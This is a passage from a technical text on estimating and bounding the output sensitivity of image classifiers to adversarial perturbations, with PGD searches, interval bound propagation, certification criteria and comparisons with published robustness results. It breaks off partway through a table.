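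For cross-entropy on the same classifier, the certificate is √5 × 0.5 = 1.12, where √5 is the steepest slope of the loss with respect to the input. This is below 1.41 even though it covers a stronger attacker. The linear limit is larger because it multiplies the steepest slope of the loss with respect to the logits by the greatest stretch of the classifier, and here the two occur in different directions. Chu describes Lipschitz limits as often conservative for this kind of reason, though they are tight for linear models when the constant is computed for the whole model at once.

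Because the certificate uses the largest rate over all data points, it can be useless for the 0-1 loss on real data. One correctly classified image very close to the decision boundary makes the curve jump to 1 almost immediately, so the limit on the extra error rate is 1 for any reasonable ε. The rate function is also hard to compute for a deep network, since it requires the worst loss at every distance. Chu therefore proposes an "adversarial score", a looser quantity that one can calculate layer by layer.

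## Estimating output sensitivity on sample points

Output sensitivity is a maximum over every permitted version of an input, and nobody can check all of them for a deep network that takes images. Searching the threat set for a large logit change gives a lower bound on this maximum, because an attacker could cause any change the search finds. Enclosing all the reachable logits in a larger, simpler shape and measuring the distance from the original logits to the farthest point of that shape gives an upper bound. The published values of variation and of the AS score come from searches.

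### The procedure

1. Choose the points from held-out data. A thousand give a usable average.
2. Fix the threat set, including its radius and the range of valid pixel values. The radius should suit the image size. Nern and colleagues used an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 for a network that reads 32 × 32 images but only 1/255 for one that reads 256 × 256 images, because enlarging a small picture to that size fills it with blocks of identical pixels.
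3. Fix the layer (logits for output sensitivity, features for the AS score) and the norm.
4. Compute the clean logits h(x) once for each point and store them. Switch off dropout and any other random component first, or the logits will differ between two runs on the same image.
5. Run PGD on the distance from h(x), starting from a random point in the threat set.
6. Repeat from several random starts and keep the largest distance found for each point.
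7. Report the mean, the median, a high quantile and a confidence interval, together with the settings of the search.

In pseudocode, with R starts, K steps and step size a:

```
for each point x in the sample:
    z = h(x)
    best = 0
    repeat R times:
        x' = a random point of C(x)
        repeat K times:
            g  = gradient of ‖h(x') − z‖₂² with respect to x'
            x' = x' + a · direction(g)
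            x' = x' moved back into C(x)
            best = max(best, ‖h(x') − z‖₂)
    S(x) = best
report the mean, quantiles and confidence interval of S(x)
```

The search is the same as the PGD attack on the loss, except that it increases the squared distance instead of the loss. The squared distance is largest at the same point as the distance and has a simpler gradient. The function direction(g) returns g divided by its ℓ2 norm for an ℓ2 ball, and the sign of each entry of g for an ℓ∞ ball.

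Moving back into an ℓ2 ball means shrinking the perturbation to length ε, and moving back into an ℓ∞ ball means clipping each entry of the perturbation to between −ε and ε. Clipping the pixel values to between 0 and 1 afterwards can only move them closer to their original values, so the point stays in the ball. Every step therefore ends in the threat set, and the search can keep the largest logit distance found at any step.

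In the worked example, the squared distance is 4δ₁² + δ₂² and its gradient is (8δ₁, 2δ₂). Suppose the search starts at δ = (0.1, 0.3) and takes steps of length 0.25. The gradient there is (0.8, 0.6), so the first step leads to (0.3, 0.45). That point is 0.54 from the clean input, outside the ball of radius 0.5, and shrinking it gives (0.277, 0.416). The search then continues as follows:

| Steps taken | Perturbation δ | Distance moved by the logits |
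|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.100, 0.300) | 0.36 |
| 1 | (0.277, 0.416) | 0.69 |
| 2 | (0.356, 0.351) | 0.79 |
| 3 | (0.412, 0.283) | 0.87 |
| 5 | (0.470, 0.170) | 0.96 |
| 10 | (0.498, 0.042) | 0.997 |

The true value is 1.0. Progress slows near the end because each step reduces the leftover δ₂ by only about a quarter.

Some starts do much worse. At (0, 0.3) the gradient has no first component, so the search moves along the second axis to (0, 0.5) and stays there, with a distance of 0.5. A random start is almost never exactly on that axis, but it can be close to it. Five steps from (0.001, 0.3) reach a distance of only 0.51. The procedure uses several starts for this reason.

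### Why the search cannot start at the clean input

PGD on the squared distance between clean and perturbed logits cannot move if it starts at the clean input. The squared distance is zero there and can't be negative, so the clean input is a minimum and the gradient is zero. Using the plain distance doesn't help, because its gradient has the distance in the denominator and is 0/0 at the clean input. PGD on the loss doesn't have this problem, since the loss usually has a nonzero gradient at the clean input.

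Any other starting point works, and a random one is the simplest. Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017) solved the same problem with a more refined method in *Virtual Adversarial Training*. Their training method penalises the largest change in a network's predicted probabilities within a small ℓ2 ball, measured by a divergence D(r) between the probabilities at x and at x + r. Like the squared distance, D is never negative and is zero at r = 0, so its gradient vanishes there. Their method has four steps.

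1. Approximate D(r) near r = 0 by its second-order term, ½ rᵀHr, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of D.
2. Note that among all r of a given length, this term is largest along the eigenvector of H with the largest eigenvalue.
3. Find that eigenvector by power iteration: take a random unit vector d, replace it by Hd scaled back to length 1, and repeat.
4. Avoid computing H, which is enormous for images, by using Hd ≈ (gradient of D at ξd) / ξ for a tiny ξ. This works because the gradient at zero is zero. Miyato and colleagues set ξ to 10⁻⁶.

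Each iteration takes one backpropagation, and Miyato and colleagues found that a single iteration was enough for good test accuracy. Measuring sensitivity requires a more accurate estimate than a training penalty does, so here the result of the iteration works better as a starting point for PGD.

The same method works for the squared logit distance, for which H = 2JᵀJ, where J is the Jacobian, the matrix of the logits' slopes with respect to the inputs. The leading eigenvector is the input direction that J stretches most. In the worked example, H is diagonal with entries 8 and 2. Power iteration from the direction of (0.1, 0.3) gives (0.8, 0.6) after one round, and the point at distance 0.5 in that direction moves the logits by 0.85. The logit change at that distance rises to 0.99 after two rounds and 0.999 after three.

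PGD's first step from the same start also pointed along (0.8, 0.6). PGD adds its step to the starting point, while power iteration discards the starting point. For a linear classifier, the second-order approximation is exact and power iteration is faster. For a deep network, the approximation is accurate only near x, and the most sensitive direction can change between x and the edge of the threat set.

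The divergence of Miyato and colleagues is unsuitable for measuring output sensitivity because it gives little weight to logit changes that barely affect the probabilities, while output sensitivity weights all logit changes equally. In the worked example, the divergence leads to the perturbation (0.474, −0.159) or its opposite, which moves the logits by 0.96. The opposite is almost exactly the perturbation that raises the cross-entropy most.

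A ξ of 10⁻⁶ can also be too small for single precision, where neighbouring numbers just above 0.5 are about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart. A vector of length 10⁻⁶ spread over 3,072 pixel values changes each by about 2 × 10⁻⁸, and rounding erases many of these changes. A search on raw pixel values needs a larger ξ or double precision.

### Steps, step sizes and restarts

PGD has to be able to cross the threat set. A random start can lie almost a full diameter from the best point, so the number of steps times the step size should be at least twice the radius, and preferably much more. The settings in the two papers differ a great deal in this respect:

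| Source and use | Radius | Steps | Step size, as a share of the radius | Total path, in radii |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nern and colleagues, AS score for images | 8/255 or 1/255 (ℓ∞) | 20 | 0.7 | 14 |
| Nern and colleagues, AS score for simple shapes | 16/255 (ℓ∞ and ℓ2) | 50 | 1.0 | 50 |
| Dai and colleagues (2025), attacks in training | 0.5 (ℓ2) | 10 | 0.15 | 1.5 |
| Dai and colleagues (2025), attacks in training | 8/255 (ℓ∞) | 10 | 0.25 | 2.5 |

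Dai and colleagues' settings are for generating training examples, where speed matters and the search is on the loss. In a measurement with their ℓ2 settings, the search could not reach the far side of the ball from some starting points.

Nern and colleagues chose 20 steps and a relative step size of 0.7 because this combination gave the highest AS scores. Choosing the settings with the most favourable result is right here, though it normally introduces bias, because each score is the average of distances that permitted perturbations actually cause. No score can exceed the true value, so the highest is the closest. For the same reason, one can keep doubling the number of steps and starts until the average stops rising. A plateau doesn't prove that the search has found the true value, since all the starts can miss the same region. A network may also have masked gradients, meaning that gradient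 search fails on its loss surface even though adversarial inputs exist.

A linear classifier can test the code, because its exact output sensitivity under an ℓ2 ball is the radius times its largest singular value. For ℓ∞ balls, only bounds are easy to compute. Dai et al. (2022) prove that the variation of a linear map with n inputs over an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε is at most 2ε√n times its largest singular value, and half of this is an upper bound on output sensitivity. They also give a lower bound based on the smallest singular value, but ε times the largest singular value is a lower bound too, because the ℓ∞ ball contains the ℓ2 ball of the same radius. In the worked example, with an ℓ∞ radius of 0.3, the bounds are 0.60 and 0.85, and the actual value is 0.67. With 3,072 inputs, the upper bound is 55 times the lower one, so the ℓ2 ball makes the better test.

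### Variation and combined threat sets

Dai and colleagues estimated variation by running PGD on two perturbed points at once, moving both to increase the distance between their outputs. The two points must start at different positions because the gradient is again zero when they coincide. Each step needs gradients at two points instead of one, so estimating variation takes about twice as much computation as estimating output sensitivity.

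Output sensitivity is also easier to compute when the attacker may choose between two threat sets, but one has to take the larger of the two sensitivities for each input before averaging. If two inputs have sensitivities 1 and 3 under one threat set and 3 and 1 under the other, the average combined sensitivity is 3, while the average under each threat set is 2.

When variation is measured over a union of threat sets, the two points whose logits are farthest apart may lie in different sets. Dai and colleagues estimated the variation over a union of an ℓ2 ball and an ℓ∞ ball as the larger of the two balls' separate variations, which leaves out these mixed pairs. For a linear map, leaving them out does not change the result, because each ball's variation is twice its sensitivity and the logits of a mixed pair can be no farther apart than the sum of the two sensitivities. For a deep network,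 it can make the estimate too low.

### Spatial and colour attacks

The search described so far needs a rule for moving a point back into the threat set, which is simple for ℓ2 and ℓ∞ balls. Attacks that bend an image or shift its colours have no such rule in terms of pixels. Each has its own parameters, such as the displacement of each pixel or the values of a colour function, and its own optimiser, which adjusts them to raise the classification loss.

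Dai and colleagues (2025) replace the classification loss in each attack's objective with the Euclidean distance between the logits (or features) of the perturbed and unperturbed images, and keep the attack's optimiser and parameter constraints. This works for every attack in their study because all of them use gradients. For the spatial and colour attacks, the step size in training is one eighth of the attack's strength limit, and that limit is 0.05 for the spatial attack stAdv and 0.06 for recolouring.

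Here too, if no pixel has moved and no colour has changed, the distance between the logits and its gradient are both zero, so the optimiser has to start from a small random distortion. Some objectives also contain other terms, such as the smoothness penalty in stAdv. If the search keeps that penalty, it maximises the distance minus the penalty and may stop at a smoother distortion that moves the logits less. One can still report the distance alone for that distortion, as long as it meets the attack's constraints.

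### Cheaper estimates

A many-step search over 1,000 images, with five starts per image and 100 steps per start, takes 500,000 gradient computations, as many as ten passes through the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. If an estimate that takes less computation is the logit distance measured at a point in the threat set, it can be too low but not too high. Other estimates may be too high.

A one-step search computes one gradient near the clean input and moves in that direction to the edge of the threat set. In the worked example, this gives 0.85 from the start used above. Dai and colleagues use a single step for their training penalty to save time. For a deep network, the error depends on how much the gradient changes between the clean input and the edge of the threat set. One can learn this only by running more steps on at least part of the sample.

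Random noise takes even less computation because it needs no gradient, but it can greatly underestimate output sensitivity when a network has many inputs. In the worked example, which has only two inputs, a random point on the edge of the ball moves the logits by 0.77 on average. If the classifier received 3,070 further inputs and ignored them all, its output sensitivity would still be 1.0, but a random perturbation of length 0.5 would typically move the logits by only 0.02, because almost all of its length would be in the ignored inputs.

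If a network is linear over the threat set, with Jacobian J, a random perturbation of length ε in n dimensions typically moves the logits by ε/√n times the root of the sum of the squared singular values of J. The worst perturbation moves them by ε times the largest singular value. If only one of 3,072 input directions affects the logits, the typical random distance is 1/√3072, or about 1/55, of the worst case. With ten logits, J has at most ten nonzero singular values, so the ratio is at most √(10/3072), or about 1/18. Miyato and colleagues describe the same contrast for their divergence, where training with random perturbations penalises the sum of the eigenvalues of H and training with the worst-case direction penalises the largest one.

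Drawing more random perturbations barely improves the estimate. If the network is sensitive in only one direction, the largest logit change among 2,000 random perturbations is about 1/15 of the worst case. The chance that a given random perturbation reaches half the worst case is below 1 in 10¹⁹⁰.

Experiments on label changes show the same weakness. In *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024) trained networks to tell apart pairs of CIFAR-10 classes. A gradient attack fooled the networks on about 90% of the test images. For each of those images, the researchers drew 2,000 random perturbations from a ball larger than the adversarial perturbation, and counted the image as misclassified if any of the 2,000 changed its label. This happened for 0.17% of the images when the ball was twice as large as the adversarial perturbation,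 2.57% at five times and 40.57% at ten times. For a standard ImageNet network, which has about 150,000 inputs, the share at ten times the size was only 2.5%.

Sutton and colleagues prove that for an input near a flat decision boundary, the chance that random noise crosses the boundary falls exponentially with the number of input dimensions. For 40% of CIFAR-10 images, at least one of 2,000 random perturbations ten times the size of the adversarial one crosses the boundary. If the boundary were flat over such distances, this would happen for about 1 in 35,000 images. Noise therefore underestimates output sensitivity by different amounts at different perturbation sizes, and no fixed factor can correct the estimate.

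Larger noise creates another problem because it can move sample points outside the threat set. The Gaussian noise in the 2025 paper has a standard deviation of 0.2 per pixel value. For a CIFAR image, the noise vector has length about 11, which is 22 times the ℓ2 radius of 0.5. The logit distance at such a point is therefore neither a lower nor an upper estimate of S(x).

Multiplying ε by the largest singular value of the Jacobian at the clean input gives an estimate without this kind of search. The estimate isn't a distance measured at an actual point, and it can be too low or too high. For a single input with clean value x = 0 and a threat set from −0.5 to 0.5, the function max(0, x − 0.25) has slope zero at the clean input, so the estimate is 0, but the true sensitivity is 0.25. A function that has slope 1 between −0.1 and 0.1 and is flat elsewhere has an estimate of 0.5 but a true sensitivity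 of 0.1. Chu makes the same point about the loss, noting that a gradient-based estimate is accurate only as the budget shrinks to zero and is not an upper bound.

### Upper bounds

An upper bound has to cover every point in the threat set, including those that no search has found. The simplest method is interval bound propagation (IBP). *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) describes how IBP passes the lowest and highest value of each input through the network, one layer at a time. If a layer's inputs have midpoints c and half-widths r, a linear layer with weights W and offset b produces outputs with midpoints Wc + b and half-widths |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. For a ReLU unit, which outputs max(0, z), IBP applies the function to both ends of the interval. The last layer gives an interval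 for each logit, and together these intervals form a box that contains all the reachable logits.

The distance from the clean logits to the farthest corner of this box is an upper bound on output sensitivity. If logit j can rise by at most u_j and fall by at most l_j, the bound is √(Σ_j max(u_j, l_j)²). In the worked example, the ball of radius 0.5 fits in a square that allows each input to change by up to 0.5. Over this square, the first logit can change by up to 1 and the second by up to 0.5, so the bound is √(1 + 0.25) ≈ 1.12.

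IBP gives loose bounds because it does not track how values depend on each other. Suppose a hidden layer holds two copies of an input that ranges from 0.5 to 1.5, and the next layer subtracts one copy from the other. The result is always 0, but interval arithmetic gives a range of −1 to 1. In a deep network, these errors accumulate from layer to layer.

IBP is especially loose for ℓ2 balls in high dimension because it encloses the ball in a box. With 3,072 inputs and a radius of 0.5, the corners of the box are 27.7 from the centre, about 55 times the radius. Using the ℓ2 norms of the rows of W in the first layer, instead of sums of absolute weights, avoids this source of looseness.

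Linear relaxation is tighter because it bounds each unit from above and below by linear functions of the input instead of constants. In the example of the two copies, it finds that the difference is zero. Its errors come from ReLU units that can be either on or off within the threat set, which De Bartolomeis, Clarysse and colleagues (2023) call unstable neurons in *How robust accuracy suffers from certified training with convex relaxations*. If the input z of such a unit ranges from l < 0 to u > 0, the usual upper bound is the line from 0 at z = l to u at z = u. At z = 0 the unit outputs 0, but the line allows −lu/(u − l), which is 0.5 when z ranges from −1 to 1. Units that stay on or off throughout the threat set cause no such error. A larger radius makes more units unstable, and De Bartolomeis and colleagues note that a relaxation that is very tight at a small radius becomes loose at a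 larger one.

Finding the smallest margin over a threat set is NP-hard, and complete verifiers, which solve the problem exactly, take exponential time in the worst case. Modern verifiers combine relaxations with branch and bound, which splits the problem into smaller cases and discards those that the relaxation settles.

Even the exact range of every logit would not give the exact output sensitivity, because the logits may not reach their extremes together. In the worked example, the ranges that give the bound of 1.12 are already exact. With ten logits, the farthest corner of the box formed by the ranges can be up to √10, or about 3.2, times as far from the original logits as the farthest reachable point. Bounding combinations of logits as well cuts off some of these corners. In the worked example, the sum and the difference of the first two logits can each change by at most 1.118, and adding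 these two limits lowers the bound from 1.12 to 1.007. IBP on the square would not give these limits, because it would let the sum change by 1.5.

The upper bound may be too high to be useful for the networks people most want to measure. Melis and colleagues say that adversarially trained networks are generally difficult to certify, and De Bartolomeis and colleagues left ImageNet out of their comparison because training with convex relaxations doesn't scale to it. Both papers also cover only balls of pixel changes. A defender will often have only the lower estimate for spatial and colour attacks.

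The table compares the methods:

| Method | Cost per input | Error | Worked example |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with K steps and R starts | K × R gradients | too low | 0.997 (10 steps, 1 start) |
| One-step search | 1 gradient | too low | 0.85 |
| Random noise on the edge of the ball | 1 forward pass per sample | far too low in high dimension | 0.77 on average; 0.02 with 3,070 ignored inputs |
| Radius × largest singular value of J | a few gradients | either way | 1.0 (exact for linear classifiers) |
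| IBP | about 2 forward passes | too high, often by a lot | 1.12 |
| Linear relaxation | grows with the number of units | too high | 1.12, or 1.007 with two extra combinations |

### Bracketing the true value

For each input x, PGD gives a lower bound L(x) on the true sensitivity S(x), and a relaxation gives an upper bound U(x). The averages of L and U over the sample points therefore bound the average sensitivity. In the worked example, ten steps of PGD and a linear relaxation with the two extra combinations give 0.997 ≤ S(x) ≤ 1.007.

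A wide bracket doesn't show which bound is loose. More steps, starts and starting methods can raise L, and tighter relaxations or branch and bound can lower U. It helps to focus this extra computation on the inputs with the largest gaps, since they contribute most to the width of the averaged bracket.

Only the upper estimate U(x) keeps the inequalities on the extra loss valid. In the worked example, IBP's 1.12 limits the rise in loss to √2 × 1.12 = 1.58, compared with 1.41 from the exact value. The lower estimate L(x) shows that the logits can move by at least that amount. If one network's L(x) is above another's U(x) on the same inputs and threat set, the first network is more sensitive on those inputs. Comparing two lower estimates cannot establish this, because the search may have worked better on one network.

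### Sampling error

The mean of S(x) over a sample also differs from its mean over all inputs. The usual standard error is the standard deviation of S(x) across the sample divided by √n. If 1,000 images give a mean of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 1.5, the standard error is 0.047 and an approximate 95% confidence interval runs from 1.91 to 2.09. Halving the interval's width takes four times as many images.

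This interval assumes that no rare, extremely sensitive inputs dominate the average. Hoeffding's inequality doesn't need that assumption, but it requires an upper bound B on S(x) for all inputs. For 1,000 images and 95% confidence, the margin is 0.043 × B. With B = 50, that is 2.1 on either side, which is too wide to be useful here. The sampling term in the theorems of Nern and colleagues and of Dai and colleagues is separate because it concerns the loss.

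Quantiles can distinguish distributions that have the same mean. A mean of 2.0 could come from 1,000 images that each have a sensitivity of 2, or from 950 with a sensitivity of 1 and 50 with a sensitivity of 21. Quantile estimates also have sampling error. For the 95th percentile of 1,000 images, a 95% confidence interval runs roughly from the 936th to the 965th smallest value, whatever the shape of the distribution.

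To compare two networks, it's better to use the same images for both and compute the standard error of the per-image differences in sensitivity. Some images are hard for both networks, and taking differences removes much of that shared variation.

A confidence interval around the PGD average covers only the sampling error, and adding images does not correct a search that stops too early. An interval that covers both errors runs from the lower end of the interval for the average of L(x) to the upper end of the interval for the average of U(x). If the relaxation in the example above gave a mean of 2.6 with a standard deviation of 2.0, the combined interval would run from 1.91 to 2.72.

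## Reading a measured value

The same output sensitivity can be harmless for one input and dangerous for another, because an attacker has to move the logits farther to change a decision with a large margin. Interpreting a measured value therefore requires comparing it with the margin for each input.

### When the decision cannot change

Suppose the network classifies x correctly with margin m(x). If

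S(x) < m(x) / √2

then no member of the threat set changes the decision. The proof has three steps.

1. *Pick a perturbation and a rival class.* Take any x′ in C(x), write Δ = h(x′) − h(x), and let j be any class other than the correct class y.
2. *Limit how much the gap between the two logits can shrink.* The perturbation changes h_y − h_j by Δ_y − Δ_j. This is the dot product of Δ with a vector that has 1 in position y, −1 in position j and 0 elsewhere. That vector has length √2, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the gap shrinks by at most √2 · ‖Δ‖₂, which is at most √2 · S(x).
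3. *Compare with the margin.* The gap started at m(x) or more, so it is still at least m(x) − √2 · S(x), which is positive. This holds for every j, so class y keeps the largest logit.

If the network misclassifies an input, the same argument works with the difference between the two largest logits in place of m(x). It then shows that the wrong answer is stable, so the criterion doesn't require a label.

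In the worked example the margin is 1.5, so the threshold is 1.5/√2 = 1.06. At radius 0.5 the output sensitivity is 1.0, so the criterion certifies that the classifier chooses class 1 everywhere in the ball. At radius 0.6 the sensitivity is 1.2, so the criterion cannot certify the decision. The decision still doesn't change in that ball, because the nearest input with a different decision is 0.67 away. A logit movement of 1.06 produces a tie only if the first logit falls by 0.75 and the second rises by 0.75, which requires changing the input by (−0.375, 0.75), a distance of 0.84. The movement of 1.2 comes from changing only the first input coordinate, which lowers the first logit to 0.8 and leaves the second at 0.5.

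Theorem 2 of Nern and colleagues is the feature version. The decision cannot change if the features move by less than

the minimum, over all classes j ≠ y, of (h_y(x) − h_j(x)) / ‖W_y − W_j‖₂

where W_y is the row of the final layer's weights for class y. The proof is the same, with W_y − W_j in place of the vector of length √2. The logit criterion is the special case in which the logits themselves count as features and the final layer is the identity. The printed theorem also allows the two sides to be equal, but two logits can then tie, so a strict inequality is safer.

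Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024) use the same ratio in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* and describe it as the distance in feature space from the input's features to the nearest decision boundary. In the worked example, the ratio is 1.5/√5 = 0.67 for class 2 and 2/2 = 1 for class 3, so the threshold is 0.67. The features in this example are the inputs, so the farthest they can move is the radius, and the feature version certifies radii of both 0.5 and 0.6. The feature version is exact here because the features can move in every direction. For a deep network, the logit version can be better, because a feature that the final layer ignores may change a lot without changing any logit.

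Sensitivity should be compared with the margin for each input, because an input can fail the criterion even when the averages meet it. Suppose two inputs have margins of 0.5 and 5.5, and both have a sensitivity of 1. The average sensitivity is below the average margin divided by √2, which is 2.12, but the first input fails the criterion. The share of inputs that meet the criterion is more informative than the averages. Like the loss bound, the comparison needs an upper estimate of S(x).

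### Raw values that mislead

The table shows the worked example and three altered versions. The last column is the sensitivity divided by the criterion's threshold, after a correction explained below, so a value under 1 certifies the decision.

| Version of the classifier | Output sensitivity | Margin | Rise in loss under attack | √2 × centred sensitivity ÷ margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| original | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
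| ten times the first input added to every logit | 9.28 | 1.5 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| every logit multiplied by 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.80 |
| logits of (2, 0.5, 0) for every input | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |

The first three classifiers make identical decisions on every input. The second adds the same input-dependent amount to all three logits, so they move together when the attacker changes the input. This addition doesn't change the softmax probabilities or the loss, but it makes the output sensitivity nine times as large.

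The remedy is to subtract the average change across the logits from each logit's change before measuring distances, as for the loss bound. This centring preserves the differences between logits, so the threshold of m(x)/√2 still applies. For the original classifier, it lowers the sensitivity at radius 0.6 from 1.2 to 1.02, which is low enough for the criterion to certify that radius. The largest radius the criterion certifies rises from 0.53 to 0.63.

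The problem is probably small when all the networks in a comparison end in a linear layer and were trained on cross-entropy. The entries of that loss's gradient with respect to the logits sum to zero, so training never changes the average row of the final layer's weight matrix W, except that weight decay shrinks it. Networks trained on other losses may differ more.

Multiplying every logit by 0.1 divides both the sensitivity and the margin by ten, so their ratio stays the same. The loss gap also falls, from 0.40 to 0.07, with no gain in robustness, while the clean loss rises from 0.31 to 0.99. A network with a smaller sensitivity and loss gap than another may simply be less confident.

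Multiplying all features by 10 and dividing the final-layer weights W by 10 leaves the logits unchanged but makes the AS score ten times as large. AS scores from different networks can therefore be compared only after accounting for their final layers. The feature criterion accounts for them automatically, because this rescaling multiplies both of its sides by 10.

An input close to the decision boundary has a margin near zero, so dividing by the margin gives a huge ratio. A few such inputs can dominate the mean, but they have little effect on the median or the share of inputs with a ratio below 1.

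The constant classifier in the last row still looks robust after centring the logits and dividing by the margin, so the figure to report is the share of inputs that are both correctly classified and certified.

### Sensitivity and telling classes apart

Even a network whose output is not constant can lose accuracy by being too insensitive. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026) studies this by comparing two ways of turning features z into class scores. An ordinary linear layer scores a class by the dot product of z with a weight vector, while an ℓ2 classifier uses the negative Euclidean distance from z to a centre for that class.

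Wang defines relative sensitivity as the change in a score divided by the score. If the features change by a distance e, the relative sensitivity of the linear score is

e · |cos γ| / (‖z‖ · |cos θ|)

where θ is the angle between the features and the weight vector, and γ is the angle between the feature change and the weight vector. For the distance score it is at most e divided by the distance from z to the centre w. That distance is at least ‖z‖ · sin θ′, where θ′ is the angle between z and w. The linear score is therefore the more sensitive one whenever |cos θ| ≤ |cos γ| · sin θ′.

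Wang found that in a ResNet-50 (a standard image network) trained on ImageNet, features typically lie at about 67° to the weights of their own class and about 90° to the weights of the others. With the ℓ2 classifier, the angles to the centres were about 74° and 101°. An attacker tries to push the features along the weight vector, which makes |cos γ| close to 1. The condition then holds by a wide margin, since cos 67° is 0.39 and sin 74° is 0.96.

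According to Wang, ℓ2 classifiers tend to be less accurate because the insensitivity that weakens an attack also reduces the natural differences between classes. DeepNCM, an earlier ℓ2 classifier, lost much of its accuracy on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes.

The trade-off is plausible, but relative sensitivity is a poor measure of it because it divides by the score instead of the margin. The linear score of a class at 90° is close to zero, so a tiny change in it is a very large relative change even when the decision is safe. Relative sensitivity can also differ between classifiers that make the same decisions. Every ℓ2 classifier makes the same decisions as some linear classifier, because the squared distance from z to w is ‖z‖² − 2z·w + ‖w‖² and the first term is the same for every class. The nearest centre is therefore the one with the largest 2z·w − ‖w‖².

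Wang observed a large difference in practice. A ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10 without adversarial training kept high accuracy under small ℓ∞ attacks with an ℓ2 classifier, but its accuracy collapsed with a linear layer. The form of the score alone cannot explain this. The two networks may have learned different features, or the gradients of the distance score may have been hard for the attack to follow.

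### Threat sets that contain real changes of class

So far, a change of decision has counted as a failure. If the threat set contains an input x′ that really belongs to another class, the network ought to change its decision. Suppose it classifies both x and x′ correctly, with margins m and m′. The gap between the two logits concerned then has to change by at least m + m′, so the argument from the criterion gives

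S(x) ≥ (m + m′) / √2

In the worked example, a ball of radius 1.1 around the original input contains the input (0.1, 1), whose logits are (0.2, 1, 0). If that input belongs to class 2, as the classifier predicts, the sensitivity has to be at least (1.5 + 0.8)/√2 = 1.63, where 1.5 and 0.8 are the margins at the two inputs. The logits of the two inputs are 1.87 apart, which is consistent with this bound. A sensitivity below 1.63 would prove that the network gets at least one of the inputs wrong or has smaller margins.

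The remedy is to keep only label-preserving changes in the threat set. *The Fourth Quadrant* (Ranade and Sahai, 2026) uses a linear model in which these changes are easy to identify. Each input has one informative coordinate with variance γ and d nuisance coordinates, each with variance 1. The label is the informative coordinate divided by √γ. The best predictor gives that coordinate weight 1/√γ and ignores the rest.

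With γ = 100, an attacker who may change any coordinates by a total distance of ε can change this predictor's output by 0.1ε. Every such change is correct because the label changes by the same amount. A label-preserving attacker can change only the nuisance coordinates, so it cannot change the output. A perfect predictor therefore has positive ordinary sensitivity but zero label-preserving sensitivity.

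Ranade and Sahai give formulas for a predictor fitted to a single training example by one gradient step. With γ = 100, d = 1,000 and the best step size, its average squared error on new inputs is 0.09, compared with 1 for always predicting zero. The vector of its weights on the nuisance coordinates has length 0.29. The nuisance part of a random input has a length of about 32 and typically moves the prediction by about 0.29. A label-preserving attacker can move the prediction that far with a change of length 1, and can move it by 1.0, one standard deviation of the label, with a change of length 3.5. Ranade and Sahai conclude that a predictor can reach low error on random test inputs before it reaches low adversarial sensitivity, and that reducing the sensitivity takes more training examples.

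Nobody has a list of nuisance coordinates for photographs. Researchers can only keep the radius small or choose changes that should preserve the label, such as a uniform shift in colour, and then inspect a sample of the perturbed images. Low sensitivity is less reassuring over a larger threat set, because the set is more likely to include changes that should alter the label.

### How closely the score follows the loss gap

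The theory gives an upper bound on the loss gap, but a network with a higher sensitivity doesn't necessarily have a larger gap. Nern and colleagues tested the relationship with two adversarially trained networks, one pretrained on CIFAR-100 and one on ImageNet. They froze the features and fitted a new final layer (linear probing) for CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST (small grey images of clothing) and Intel Image (photographs of scenes such as forests and streets). Dividing the loss gap by 2 · L(W), the factor from the ℓ∞ version of the bound, gives a scaled loss gap that cannot exceed the AS score.

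| Pretraining | Task | AS score | Scaled loss gap | Loss gap | Robust accuracy | Inputs meeting the feature criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.98 | 0.08 | 0.74 | 42.2% | 13.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | Intel Image | 1.05 | 0.08 | 0.47 | 56.8% | 26.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | Fashion-MNIST | 2.11 | 0.09 | 0.80 | 56.2% | 10.1% |
| ImageNet | Intel Image | 2.75 | 0.05 | 0.14 | 85.3% | 56.2% |
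| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 15.7 | 1.11 | 4.14 | 16% | 0.1% |
| ImageNet | Fashion-MNIST | 53.2 | 2.33 | 9.4 | 0% | 0% |

The scaled loss gap was always 12 to 55 times smaller than the score. For Fashion-MNIST with the ImageNet network, the bound allows the loss to rise by more than 200, but the loss rose by 9.4.

The score separates the two very poor results at the bottom of the table from the other four cases, but it is of little use among those four. The ImageNet network has a higher score on Intel Image than the CIFAR-100 network has on any task, but also the smallest loss gap and the highest robust accuracy. This is partly because the radius is 1/255 for the ImageNet network and 8/255 for the CIFAR-100 network, and partly because the two networks' features have different scales.

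Every image that met the feature criterion kept its class under attack. On CIFAR-10, 13.4% of the images met the criterion and 42.2% were robust, so the criterion identified about a third of the robust images. It identified 18% of them on Fashion-MNIST with the same network and 66% on Intel Image with the ImageNet network. Nern and colleagues estimated the feature movement with PGD, so the true shares may be lower but not higher. A second table in their paper gives 11.3% for CIFAR-10 and 4.6% for Fashion-MNIST in the same setting, and the paper does not explain the difference.

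Nern and colleagues also expected images that meet the criterion to survive stronger attacks. At twice the radius, 18.4% of CIFAR-10 images were still robust, more than the 11.3% that met the criterion at the original radius. This is consistent with their expectation, but the two percentages don't show that the images that met the criterion were among those still robust.

The score is most reliable when the network stays the same and the data change gradually. Nern and colleagues corrupted CIFAR-100 images with increasing amounts of noise or blur and fitted a new final layer each time. For clean images, the score was 0.835 and the loss gap was 0.82. These rose to 0.949 and 1.0 at the strongest noise, and to 1.195 and 1.3 at the strongest blur. Across all seven datasets, the score and the gap rose together, and the gap stayed between 0.98 and 1.09 times the score.

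Larger changes to the data weaken the relationship. CIFAR-10 images have to be enlarged for the ImageNet network, and the researchers tried three sizes:

| Image size | AS score | Loss gap | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 × 256 | 15.7 | 4.14 | 92% | 16% |
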